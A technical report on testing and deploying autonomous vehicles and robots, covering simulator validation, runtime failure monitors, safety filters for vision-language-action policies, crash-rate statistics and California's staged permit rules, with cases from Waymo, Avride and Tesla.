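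These tests measure competence. Kusano and colleagues say the tests don't estimate a crash rate, because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur. Suppose the Driver collides in 10 scenarios in a group and NIEON in 12. The Driver passes, but if its 10 are everyday situations and NIEON's 12 are rare ones, it would crash more often than NIEON on real roads. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how a developer can estimate risk by multiplying how often each scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and the severity of the injuries, then adding up the results across the whole ODD.

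Waymo runs the tests entirely in simulation, so before each new driverless launch it repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. It checks that the simulator produces at least as many collisions as the track, and that in most runs the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one, meaning that it has braked no sooner. This is a sensible test of whether the simulator is too optimistic, but as described it compares collision totals, so the simulator could pass with eight collisions to the track's six even if they happened in different scenarios. The track tests use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists that the car can hit safely, so Waymo learns less from them about fast collisions between vehicles. The tests also leave out sensor failures, which Waymo covers elsewhere.

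These tests later became one of the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve a release. They are better evidence about the simulator than most developers publish about theirs, but Waymo's own staff designed, ran and reported the tests.

### Generated video as a testing ground

Conventional simulators need engineers to model every object, which is slow for a robot that may have to handle anything in a kitchen. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used a video generator instead. They all work at Google DeepMind, which also built the policies they tested. They trained the company's Veo 2 video model on robot data to generate what the robot's four cameras would see next, given an image of a scene and a series of planned robot movements. The policy responds to the generated images with new movements, and the process repeats for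 eight seconds.

Choromanski and colleagues compared the simulator's results with more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model (VLA) on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. People judged whether each attempt succeeded. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were always lower.

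Choromanski and colleagues then edited the images to add unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys on the table would hurt performance least, a new background would hurt it more, and a new object to pick up would hurt it most. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, and the ranking error was 0.06, where 0 is perfect. If a simulator swapped the top two of three policies with real success rates of 80%, 70% and 40%, the ranking error would be 0.067.

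A correct ranking is enough to choose between two policies, but it can't establish that either is safe. If a simulator halved every success rate, turning 90% into 45% and 80% into 40%, the ranking and the correlation would both be perfect, yet the better policy's failure rate would appear as 55% instead of 10%. Underestimating task success is an error on the cautious side, but the same simulator could also underestimate harm. A robot that fails to reach an object in the simulation may also fail to reach a person's hand next to it, so the simulation would miss a contact that could happen in reality.

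In two safety tests, the simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" and closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close it. Choromanski and colleagues repeated both scenes with real props, and the robot did the same. This is good evidence that the simulator can find real faults without putting anyone at risk. But they don't report how many of its other predicted failures were real or how many real failures it missed. The simulator also has trouble with contact and small objects, and it sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere, which could hide a dangerous collision or create a false one.

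Waymo generates driving scenes for simulation. In the Simulator it described in 2025, engineers can use text to change the weather or time of day on a real street, and use separate controls to set the traffic lights and other road users. The resulting camera and lidar data can be entirely synthetic. The Simulator's 2026 successor, the Waymo World Model, builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and can produce events that the fleet has probably never recorded, such as a tornado.

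This could fill some of the gaps that limit importance sampling and log replay. It also makes the simulator harder to check, because testers can't stage events such as tornadoes on a track. Waymo's 2025 account gives no figures for how closely the outcomes of its simulated drives match real ones. The earlier comparison with track tests doesn't establish this for generated scenes, because most of those simulations used recorded sensor data. A similar comparison for generated scenes could start with ordinary events that Waymo can stage, such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a van in the rain.

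### Does fixing simulated faults reduce real ones?

None of these studies follows a fault from its discovery in simulation, through a repair, to a lower failure rate on the road. Fremont and colleagues diagnosed Apollo's faults but didn't report repairing and retesting the software. Waymo repairs the faults it finds, but so many other things change between releases that we can't tell from its crash rate how much the simulated scenarios contributed.

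A software repair can pass a test in the exact scenario that engineers recreated but fail in a slightly different one. It can also cause new failures, as when a car that brakes earlier for pedestrians also brakes for shadows and is hit from behind. Engineers can check for both problems by testing variations they didn't use for the repair and by rerunning older scenarios, but only in situations the simulator can represent.

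Confirming a repair's benefit on the road takes a lot of driving. If a fault causes one crash per million miles, an unrepaired fleet would still have a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without such a crash. Counting near misses could require less driving. If they are 100 times as common as these crashes, 30,000 miles without one would be equally strong evidence that near misses have become rarer. The developer would then have to show that the repair also reduces crashes. The clearest evidence would come from installing the repair in a randomly chosen half of the fleet and comparing the two halves. Withholding a repair for a known danger is hard to justify, but a company that introduces updates gradually could get much of the same information by randomly choosing which cars get the update first.

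### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

Critics of scenario testing argue that the number of possible situations is practically infinite, so passing any list of tests proves little. Op den Camp and de Gelder accept the premise and propose pooling the scenario databases of different organisations and countries. This should help with situations that are rare in one place and common in another, such as trams or deep snow, but not with those missing from every database.

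Developers don't need to test every situation, because many are equivalent. Kusano and colleagues give the example of a vehicle pulling out of a driveway into the nearest lane. The result is likely to be the same whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five, so one test can cover all such roads. If developers group situations sensibly, a manageable number of tests could cover most of the situations that matter.

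Grouping similar situations for testing works only if the learned policy also treats them as equivalent. People know that a truck's colour doesn't affect whether to brake for it, but a neural network may miss a white truck against a bright sky. Kusano and colleagues mention vehicle colour as an example of a detail that would make the number of scenarios unmanageable if engineers tested every value. Developers can test the assumption by randomly varying supposedly irrelevant details. If the results change, the groups are too broad.

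Statistics can also give a rough idea of how much is missing. A rule devised by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 conflicts with other road users, and 40 types of conflict appear only once, about 0.4% of future conflicts should be of a type not yet in the records. If a car has one conflict every 1,000 miles, it will meet a new type about every 250,000 miles, and a fleet that drives 3 million miles a week will meet about 12 a week.

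This result strongly counters the claim that nothing can be known about unknown scenarios, but the estimate holds only while traffic and the ODD stay the same, and it does not measure severity. The missing 0.4% of scenarios could be harmless or could account for most of the deaths. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to show that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and recommends doing so through exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests. After release, manufacturers must also monitor whether their estimate of that risk was accurate.

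## Experiments with runtime monitors and action filters on robots

Some failures will come from situations that no test scenario covered, so a robot also needs safeguards that work while it operates. Researchers have tested two such safeguards, runtime monitors and safety filters, with learned policies. Most trials are simulated, though some use real robot arms. The filter tests measure whether the filter reduces collisions. The monitor tests mostly measure whether an alarm goes off when the robot fails, not whether the alarm prevents harm.

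### What a monitor can check

A monitor can look for inputs unlike those the policy learned from. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, do this with a network trained only on successful runs. The network learns to turn each observation (camera features and the robot's own position) into random noise, but unfamiliar observations produce values too large for ordinary noise. In one of their simulated tasks, an observation is a list of 274 numbers. If the network turned it into ideal noise, the squares of the resulting numbers would add up to about 274 and rarely exceed 330, so a total of 400 would be a strong sign of an unfamiliar scene.

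*SAFE* (2025) points out that VLAs are meant to handle new tasks, so a monitor that treated every unfamiliar scene as a failure would be too restrictive.

A monitor can also check for agreement between sensors, which Or lists among the evidence a system should have before it authorises an action. Suppose the warehouse robot's wheel sensors show it driving straight at a wall at 1.2 m/s. The measured distance to the wall should fall by 0.6 m in half a second. If it falls by only 0.3 m, the wheels may be slipping or the distance reading may be out of date. The monitor can't determine which from those two numbers, but the mismatch is a good reason to slow the robot down.

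Erratic actions are a third warning sign. Many policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. Consecutive plans overlap, so a monitor can compare their actions for the same moment. STAC does this by generating many plans at every step, 256 in the tests by Xu and colleagues. It took 1.45 s per step, compared with 0.04 s for their own method on the same task. The warehouse robot would travel 1.74 m during a STAC check, almost twice its stopping distance.

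The monitor in *SAFE* is a small network that takes as input the VLA's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before it produces an action. It learns from past runs which patterns go with failure. People only need to label each run as a success or a failure, not mark the moment it went wrong. The check adds less than a millisecond. However, *SAFE* had to train separate monitors for two versions of the same VLA because their internal features differed, so a developer who retrains a policy will probably have to retrain its monitor too.

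A vision-language model can compare recent camera images with the instruction and judge whether the robot is making progress. This could catch a robot that smoothly puts a cup on the wrong shelf, which a check for erratic actions would miss. But large models are slow, so Xu and colleagues left out the vision-language part of STAC. The models can also be inaccurate, as Tabbara and colleagues found when they asked them to recognise failures in still images.

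### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must be to trigger an alarm. *SAFE* and Xu and colleagues both use conformal prediction, the method that can give motion forecasters their margins, but with a threshold that varies over the course of a run. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Record successful runs and split them into two groups.
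2. Use the first group to calculate the average score at each moment.
3. For each run in the second group, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds that average at any moment.
4. Choose a margin large enough to cover 95% of those amounts, and set the threshold at the average plus the margin.

A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm at any point. As with forecasts, the guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same mix as the calibration runs. It also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

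The guarantee also requires enough calibration runs. If 12 runs set the margin, even a margin equal to the largest excess among them leaves a 1 in 13 chance (7.7%) that the next successful run will exceed it. Limiting that chance to 5% requires at least 19 runs. In their physical tests, Xu and colleagues used 12 to 23 runs to set each margin, so some of their thresholds could not guarantee the 5% they aimed for.

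### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot fails in 1 of 100 episodes, and its monitor detects 95% of failures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. In 10,000 episodes there are 100 failures, which cause 95 real alarms, and 9,900 successes, which cause 495 false ones:

share of alarms that are real = 95 ÷ (95 + 495) = 16%

If the policy improves and fails in 1 of 1,000 episodes, the share of alarms that are real drops to 2%, even though the monitor is as good as before. At the original failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for half the alarms to be real.

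Each false alarm triggers a fallback. A robot that performs 200 tasks a day would stop needlessly about ten times, and its operators might start to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

One remedy is to follow a fast monitor with a slower check, such as a vision-language model that runs only after an alarm. If the second check confirms 95% of real alarms and dismisses 90% of false ones, about 90 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so 65% are real. Together, the two would catch 90% of failures, compared with 95% for the monitor alone. This assumes that the second check's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, which developers would have to test.

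Laboratory tests can hide the problem because they include so many failures. In the physical tests in *SAFE*, half the runs were failures. At that failure rate, a monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce alarms that were correct 95% of the time, compared with 16% in the example above.

### Monitors on simulated and real robots

*SAFE* tested its monitor on OpenVLA and on versions of π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The simulated tests used LIBERO-10 and SimplerEnv, two collections of household-style tasks. In the physical tests, a Franka arm did tasks such as closing a drawer and putting a marker in a cup. *SAFE* trained the monitor on some of the tasks and kept others back to test whether it could detect failures on new tasks.

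The table shows how often the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful run. Guessing would give 50%.

| Policy | Setting | Runs collected | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-10, simulated | 500 | 73% | 73% |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO-10, simulated | 500 | 90% | 80% |
| π0 | LIBERO-10, simulated | 500 | 74% | 73% |
| π0 (a reproduction) | SimplerEnv, simulated | 800 | 90% | 85% |
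| π0-FAST | Franka arm, physical | 780 | 87% | 64% |

The weakest result, 64%, is for new tasks on a real arm, the test closest to a general-purpose robot at work. The best alternative in the same test reached 60%. *SAFE* suggests that the physical tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

In the LIBERO simulations, successful runs end early while failed runs continue to the time limit, so a monitor could score well just by tracking elapsed time. *SAFE* prevents this by evaluating every run of a task at the point where the shortest run ends.

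False alarms were harder to control. With thresholds set on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, the false-alarm rate stayed close to its target in two of the five settings and exceeded it in the other three. The new tasks don't come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply.

The monitor's warning time also varies. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40% of failures after the first time step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the monitor was probably detecting starting scenes that the policy handles badly. An alarm that early lets the robot decline the task. *SAFE* also illustrates two failures on the real arm. In one, the alarm came after the robot had frozen, and in the other, after an object had slipped from the gripper. Stopping at that point could prevent further trouble but not the drop. Nobody intervened during the runs, so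 the monitor did not change how many failed.

Xu and colleagues, who mostly work at the Toyota Research Institute, tested smaller policies that each perform a single task. Their main simulated tests covered four tasks, each with 1,000 runs in ordinary conditions and a set of 2,000 in which the camera sometimes shifted 10 cm partway through. On a real two-armed Franka robot, the policies either folded a towel or picked up a fallen cup and wiped up the spill.

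Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use whichever scoring method did best in each setting, so a developer who had to choose one in advance should expect somewhat worse results. If a monitor detected 74% of failures and raised no alarm in 74% of successes, and the robot failed in 1 of 100 episodes, fewer than 3% of its alarms would come from episodes that failed.

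The monitors performed especially poorly when conditions changed. The researchers crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white cleaning towel with a green one. Many methods flagged most of these runs, including successful ones, when their thresholds had been set in ordinary conditions. Xu and colleagues argue that some of the successes were so slow or jerky that perhaps they should count as failures. Thresholds set using successful runs from the new conditions worked better, but a robot has no such runs when it first encounters a change.

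Their method usually raised alarms before a successful run would have finished. STAC was much slower. In a simulated task where the robot places a square nut on a peg, its average alarm came after 352 steps, while a successful run took 151. Even an alarm that comes before the usual finishing time may not come before the failure. In the same task, for example, the score from Xu and colleagues jumped as the gripper lost hold of the nut.

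### Filters that change a VLA's actions

A filter changes what the robot does, so a test can measure collisions with and without it. *VLSA* adds its ellipsoid-based barrier filter, AEGIS, to the vision-language-action model π0.5. A vision-language model identifies the single most critical obstacle, and other software locates it using depth data.

The guarantee covers only the gripper assembly and that one obstacle, so the robot's elbow could still hit something, and the gripper could hit a second object. It also assumes that the ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle. To remove stray readings, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which could also remove a real part of it, such as the handle of a mug.

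The simulated tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 episodes. Each of its 16 tasks has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target and one with an obstacle in the robot's path, and each version is repeated 50 times with random changes to the objects' positions. *VLSA* reports that the filter improved obstacle avoidance by over 50% and task success by nearly 10% in simulation. The researchers also tried the filter on a real robot.

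A filter can raise or lower a robot's task completion, depending on whether the robot can still reach its goal within the constraint. When an obstacle blocks the way, avoiding it can help the robot finish the job. But in the test by Tabbara and colleagues, a filter cut task completion from 100% to 40%.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier condition while the VLA is generating its actions, rather than correcting each action afterwards. On SafeLIBERO, the robot avoided collisions in 82.81% of episodes and completed the task in 81.62%. Both rates were higher than with no filter or with a filter that corrects single actions. But the remaining collision rate of about 17% is still far too high for a robot working near people.

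These two percentages also don't show how often the robot completed the task without a collision. In the *VLSA* tests, a collision doesn't end the episode, so a robot can knock over a bottle and still count as successful. If the same rule applied in the later test, the share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free could be anywhere from 64% to 82%. Reporting that share would make filters easier to compare.

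### Training the policy to avoid hazards

Developers can also train the policy itself to propose fewer dangerous actions. SafeVLA, which adds safety constraints to reinforcement learning, is a well-known example. *ShieldVLA* (2026) explains that such methods usually penalise unsafe behaviour during training, so the policy learns to maximise

task reward − λ × expected safety cost

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The weakness is that the cost is an average. A limit of 1 unit per episode would allow 99 harmless episodes and one with a cost of 100. If λ is too high, on the other hand, the policy may become too cautious to finish its work.

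*ShieldVLA* tries to avoid this trade-off by training a second network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. Training rewards progress on the task while the robot can stay safe, and recovery when it is near danger. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, this method reduced the total safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 13 percentage points compared with SafeVLA. The safety cost depends on how the researchers score each kind of unsafe behaviour, so a 57% reduction doesn't mean 57% fewer accidents. A vision-language model supplies safety scores for training, so its mistakes can carry over into the policy.

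A real robot may also do dangerous things while it is being trained. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a VLA using a video world model's predictions of how unsafe its actions would be, so the policy can make some of its mistakes in generated scenes. The policy can learn only about hazards that the world model reproduces.

*VLSA* objects that all such training makes safety a goal to balance against others and sets no hard limit on what the robot does in an unfamiliar scene. That is a good reason to keep a filter, but training might also reduce spills or careless handling, which are hard to write as constraints. A developer could use both if someone tests them together.

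### Testing the layers together

The studies above each focus on one kind of safeguard. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a stack. It describes a system that checks whether an agent is allowed to carry out an action, monitors the action as it happens and starts a recovery procedure if something goes wrong. The paper compares this system with five alternatives in 1,000 randomised, simulated trials.

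The system blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other systems that checked actions in advance did about equally well. But when conditions changed during an action, the full system detected 61.3% of the resulting violations, while the alternatives detected none. The full system also reduced the share of runs that continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%, and 90.7% of its recovery attempts succeeded.

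This is the most direct evidence here that a second layer can catch what the first one misses. The first layer checks an action before it starts, so it can't respond to what happens afterwards. But the improvement comes from monitoring and recovery together, so we can't tell how much each contributes. The trials also test how well software enforces rules in a simulation, so they don't show whether it would prevent injuries around a real robot.

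To measure the effect of each layer, researchers would need to test every combination. With a filter, a monitor that can stop the robot and a safety-trained policy, there are eight combinations, from no safeguards to all three. Such a test could show that the monitor adds little once the filter is in place, or that the filter's corrections set off the monitor because they look like erratic behaviour. Experiments like this appear to be rare. In their survey of embodied AI, Feng and colleagues call for interactive tests, in which the robot's actions affect what happens next, to cover risks across several parts of a system.

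### Small samples and staged hazards

The physical tests are too small to measure rare failures. In the towel-folding task under ordinary conditions, Xu and colleagues' robot failed in 2 of 50 runs, so a monitor's measured detection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In one of the spill-cleaning tests with a green towel, the robot failed in 12 of 50 runs. A monitor that caught all 12 failures could still miss up to 22% of such failures in the long run, at 95% confidence.

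Showing that a safeguard prevents failures takes many more runs. Suppose a robot fails in 10% of runs and a filter cuts that to 5%. Researchers would need about 430 runs each with and without the filter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the failure rate fell from 1% to 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 of each. At two minutes per run, the first experiment would take about 29 hours of robot time and the second more than 300.

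Testing three layers together can take less than three times as long as testing one. Researchers could estimate the average effect of each layer from the same set of roughly 860 runs, divided among the eight on/off combinations so that each layer is active in half of them. Testing whether one layer changes the effect of another would take about four times as many runs to detect a difference of the same size.

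Researchers save time by staging hazards, as SafeLIBERO does by placing an obstacle in every episode. Staged tests are a sensible way to find out whether a filter can prevent a collision, but they don't measure how often the filter would be needed in ordinary use or how often it would interfere unnecessarily. Suppose an obstacle is in the way in 50 of 10,000 ordinary tasks, and the robot would hit it every time without a filter. A filter that prevents 80% of those collisions but causes 1% of the other tasks to fail would prevent 40 collisions and cause about 100 failed tasks. That could be worthwhile if the obstacle is a child's hand, but not if it is a cardboard box.

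The monitor studies show that a policy's inputs, actions and internal features contain useful information about failure, including on real robots. The filter studies show that changing a VLA's actions can prevent collisions in simulation, sometimes while improving task success. A physical trial could test whether these benefits hold when the layers work together. It would randomly switch each safeguard on and off, let alarms stop the robot, and count both collisions and unfinished tasks. Soft obstacles and dummy hands would let researchers run it without putting anyone at risk.

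## What staged deployment can show at each step

Trials with robot arms and trials on test tracks are too short to show how often rare failures occur. To find out how often a driverless car crashes in ordinary use, a developer has to operate it among other people. Staged deployment limits how many people face the risk while there is still little evidence about how often failures occur. Driverless cars are the best-documented case, because regulators publish the conditions for some of the steps and collect reports of what goes wrong.

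### The usual stages

Developers of self-driving cars usually start on a closed track, then move to public roads with a human supervisor in the car. They then operate with no human driver in the vehicle, called rider-only operation, at first without passengers and later as a limited public service. After that, they expand to more places, higher speeds, more kinds of weather and larger fleets. Each stage adds something the previous one left out, which suggests what evidence should let developers continue and what should send them back to an earlier stage.

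| Stage | What it adds | Grounds for going on | Grounds for stepping back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Real brakes, tyres and sensors | The car avoids staged hazards, and its fallback works when engineers introduce faults | A failure that simulation did not predict |
| Supervised public driving | Real traffic | Few takeovers that prevented a crash | A new kind of dangerous takeover |
| Driverless, no passengers | Nobody in the car to correct it | Safe stops and quick recovery after faults | A failed fallback, or a crash a good driver would have avoided |
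| Limited public service | Riders, pick-ups and many more miles | Crashes and near misses below limits the developer chose in advance | The same failure again after a repair |
| Expansion | New roads, speeds or weather, or more cars | Tests and supervised miles in the new conditions | Repeated near misses in the new conditions |

### The rule of three

A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If a car has λ serious crashes per mile on average, the chance that it has none in n miles is

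chance of no crashes = e^(−λn)

Setting the chance of no serious crashes in n million miles, e^(−λn), to 5% gives λn = ln 20, or about 3. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, is therefore about 3 ÷ n. This is called the rule of three. To show a rate below 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a developer needs about 14.3 million miles (3 ÷ 0.21) without one.

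The formula assumes that crashes are independent and occur at a constant rate. Betschinske and colleagues list both among the assumptions for the calculations in ISO 21448. Crashes may not be independent when cars run the same software. For example, the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, California, in November 2026. If the same fault caused all three entries, they were closer to one event than to three independent ones.

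A car that is safer than the target can easily fail a test that allows no serious crashes. If its true serious-crash rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of covering 14.3 million miles without one. After one serious crash, the developer needs 22.6 million miles in total to support the same claim, and after two, 30 million.

Showing that something is wrong takes much less driving. If the true rate were 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the chance of two or more in the first million miles would be only 2%. A regulator can therefore reasonably order a return to an earlier stage on far less evidence than it would need to approve the next one.

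Deaths are so rare that driving enough miles to measure their rate is impractical. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated the required mileage in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse than that rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

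A larger fleet accumulates miles faster, but it is no longer a small deployment. Even at 3 million miles a week, a fleet would take 21 months to cover 275 million miles. Decisions about the early stages therefore have to rely on more frequent events, such as minor crashes and near misses.

### What engineers know before the first mile

The rule of three uses road miles alone. According to BMW engineers and their co-authors, a developer who treats the car as a black box needs a substantial fleet and many years of driving to show that it is reasonably safe. They call this the "approval trap". Their paper, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), describes how BMW tried to avoid it for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

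In one simplified example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times, respectively. If their misses are independent, the chance that the car fails to brake is about 1 in 90,000. Supporting the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops, 100 times as many encounters.

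Testing sensors separately reduces the road miles needed only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose a developer assumes independence and estimates that two sensors will fail together in 1 encounter in 100,000. If a common cause defeats both in 1 in 10,000, the true failure rate is about ten times the estimate. Component tests are still useful evidence, but the developer has to combine them with road miles without overweighting them.

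Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to do this. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a full set of probabilities for every possible crash rate, and an optimistic choice can determine the answer. The conservative version asks engineers for a claim they can defend and then assumes the worst about everything else:

1. Before the road test, the engineers claim a probability θ that the crash rate is no higher than some very good rate, ε. Their evidence might be design reviews, simulation and component tests.
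2. They choose the target rate p that they want to show the car stays below.
3. If the car is good, the calculation assumes its rate is exactly ε, which gives it the least credit for a clean record.
4. If it isn't, the calculation assumes a rate only just above p. Such a car misses the target but has the best possible chance of a clean record.

After n miles without a crash, confidence that the car meets the target is then at least

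θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Take p as 0.21 serious crashes per million miles and ε as a tenth of that. The prior claim makes a large difference to how many clean miles give 95% confidence:

| Prior confidence in the very good rate | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15.6 million |
| 70% | 11.1 million |
| 90% | 4.0 million |
| 95% | None |

If engineers start with 50% confidence that the system meets its target, the method requires more miles than the rule of three, while starting at 95% assumes what they wanted to show. The useful range lies between these figures, where the main difficulty is justifying a starting confidence such as 90%. The best support would be a long list of earlier systems that passed the same reviews and later met their targets, but few driverless systems have been on the road long enough to provide one.

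After a crash, the method's estimate of confidence that the car is good also falls to zero. This is because the worst case is now that a good car would never crash, and the crash has ruled that out. To get a useful answer, engineers have to defend another claim, such as a minimum crash rate that no real car could go below.

### When the software or the city changes

All these calculations assume that the miles come from the car being assessed, but developers change its software often. Between 5 January and 26 March 2026, Avride, whose robotaxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas, released three updates that affected lane changes. Even if its 223 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would need almost two years to cover 14.3 million miles.

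After an update, miles driven on earlier software are still useful evidence because most of the software may be unchanged, but they shouldn't all count in full because a small change can introduce a new failure. Favarò and colleagues describe such an approach at Waymo, which judges each release for a particular vehicle, operational design domain (ODD), set of locations and deployment size. Earlier miles can support the estimates Waymo makes before a release, but it still has to check them against data from the new release on the road.

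A similar calculation shows how many old miles carry over to a new city. Suppose a fleet has driven 20 million miles without a serious crash, and 90% of driving in the new city is like the old. The rule of three limits the rate on familiar roads to 0.15 per million miles, which contributes 0.135 to the new city's overall rate. To keep the total below 0.21, the rate in unfamiliar conditions, such as streets with trams, has to be below 0.75 per million miles. That takes 4 million clean miles in those conditions. (The combined claim has at least 90% confidence, because each of the two bounds can be wrong 5% of the time.)

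If the cars drove around the new city without targeting tram routes, they would need 40 million miles to collect those 4 million miles on tram routes. A developer who sends supervised cars to the tram routes can collect them ten times sooner, and learns more per mile than one who tracks only total mileage.

### California's permits in late 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for three of the stages: testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Its current rules date from 28 April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allows members of the public to ride in a test car if they don't pay.

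California requires at least 100,000 test miles for light vehicles before driverless commercial service, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 50,000 of those miles under the driverless permit, throughout the intended operational design domain. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one, although some of these miles can be in other states.

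By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a serious crash show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, almost 300 times the 0.21 target. Showing that the rate is below the target would take about 14.3 million miles without a serious crash. All companies with California test permits together drove a little over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Requiring 14.3 million from each company would exclude almost every developer, including those with safe cars.

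The mileage conditions can therefore screen out cars that fail often, but showing that a car has a low crash rate requires other evidence. California requires developers to describe a safety case and its evidence, and the DMV can consult outside experts about it. Applicants must also report crashes, certain braking events and times when a driverless car became immobilised.

After deployment, a company needs approval before it adds a road type, area or vehicle model, raises the maximum speed by more than 15 mph, changes its operating hours or removes a restriction, such as one on driving in bad weather. For a light vehicle, approval requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles. The company doesn't need approval to update its software or enlarge its fleet, even though new software could change the car's driving far more than an extra hour of service would. Requiring approval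 for every update would delay urgent repairs, but without that requirement the company decides whether its earlier test miles are still valid evidence.

The DMV can also move a company back a stage. It can reduce the fleet, area or hours, exclude road types, or require a test driver in the car. It can do so at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", even if no one has been hurt. That finding requires a substantial likelihood that a severe injury will occur before an investigation can finish.

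### Human supervisors at Avride and Tesla

During supervised driving, the human in the car is an extra layer of the stack, so the crash record measures the car and the human together. If supervisors prevent nine in ten of the crashes the car would otherwise have, 14.3 million miles without a serious crash show only that the car alone would have fewer than 2.1 serious crashes per million miles, ten times the target. Before removing the supervisor, a developer needs to know how many takeovers prevented a crash.

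Avride's record shows how weak this layer can be. On 6 May 2026 the US road-safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving Avride's fleet of about 200 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) states that a human operator was in the driver's seat during every crash. The videos show cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects. The crashes damaged property and led to one alleged minor injury. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) notes that some happened when other drivers turned into the robotaxis, and that only one report mentions an operator trying to intervene.

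Avride says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the system could veer or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane and leave the operator too little time to prevent a collision. If a car moves sideways at 1 m/s and the next vehicle is 1 m away, the operator has one second to notice, take the wheel and correct the car's path.

This doesn't explain the stationary objects, but supervisors have less time to react to them than it seems. A car approaching a parked truck at 10 m/s would normally start braking gently (at 2 m/s²) from 25 m away. Until then, a car that is about to fail looks the same as one that isn't. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² has to begin 6.25 m before the truck, so the supervisor has less than two seconds to realise that the car should have braked and then brake.

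Crash reports leave out the crashes that operators prevented, so these 16 crashes could have come from 20 dangerous manoeuvres or from 2,000. Avride compared the crashes with its takeover and near-miss records, but its recall report gives no totals. The report also refers to 21 incidents, while NHTSA's summary gives 16.

The repairs strengthened other layers. The three updates restricted sideways moves and blocked lane changes when the system detected a conflict, and a later one added a collision warning for the operator. Avride says the updates fixed the problem and that all its cars had them by 27 April. The incidents NHTSA cited continued into April, so we can't tell from them whether the repairs worked.

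Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat as a monitor, and in January 2026 it began to run some cars without one. Tesla has reported crashes from the service to NHTSA, but the federal crash reports don't state the fleet's mileage. Measuring the effect of removing the monitors would require separate totals for the miles driven with and without them.

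In an invented example, a company reports ten crashes in a million miles with monitors and five in 100,000 miles without them. The number of crashes fell by half, but the crash rate rose from 10 to 50 per million miles. These rates might still mislead if the company removed monitors first on its easiest routes, so a fair comparison would use the same streets and hours.

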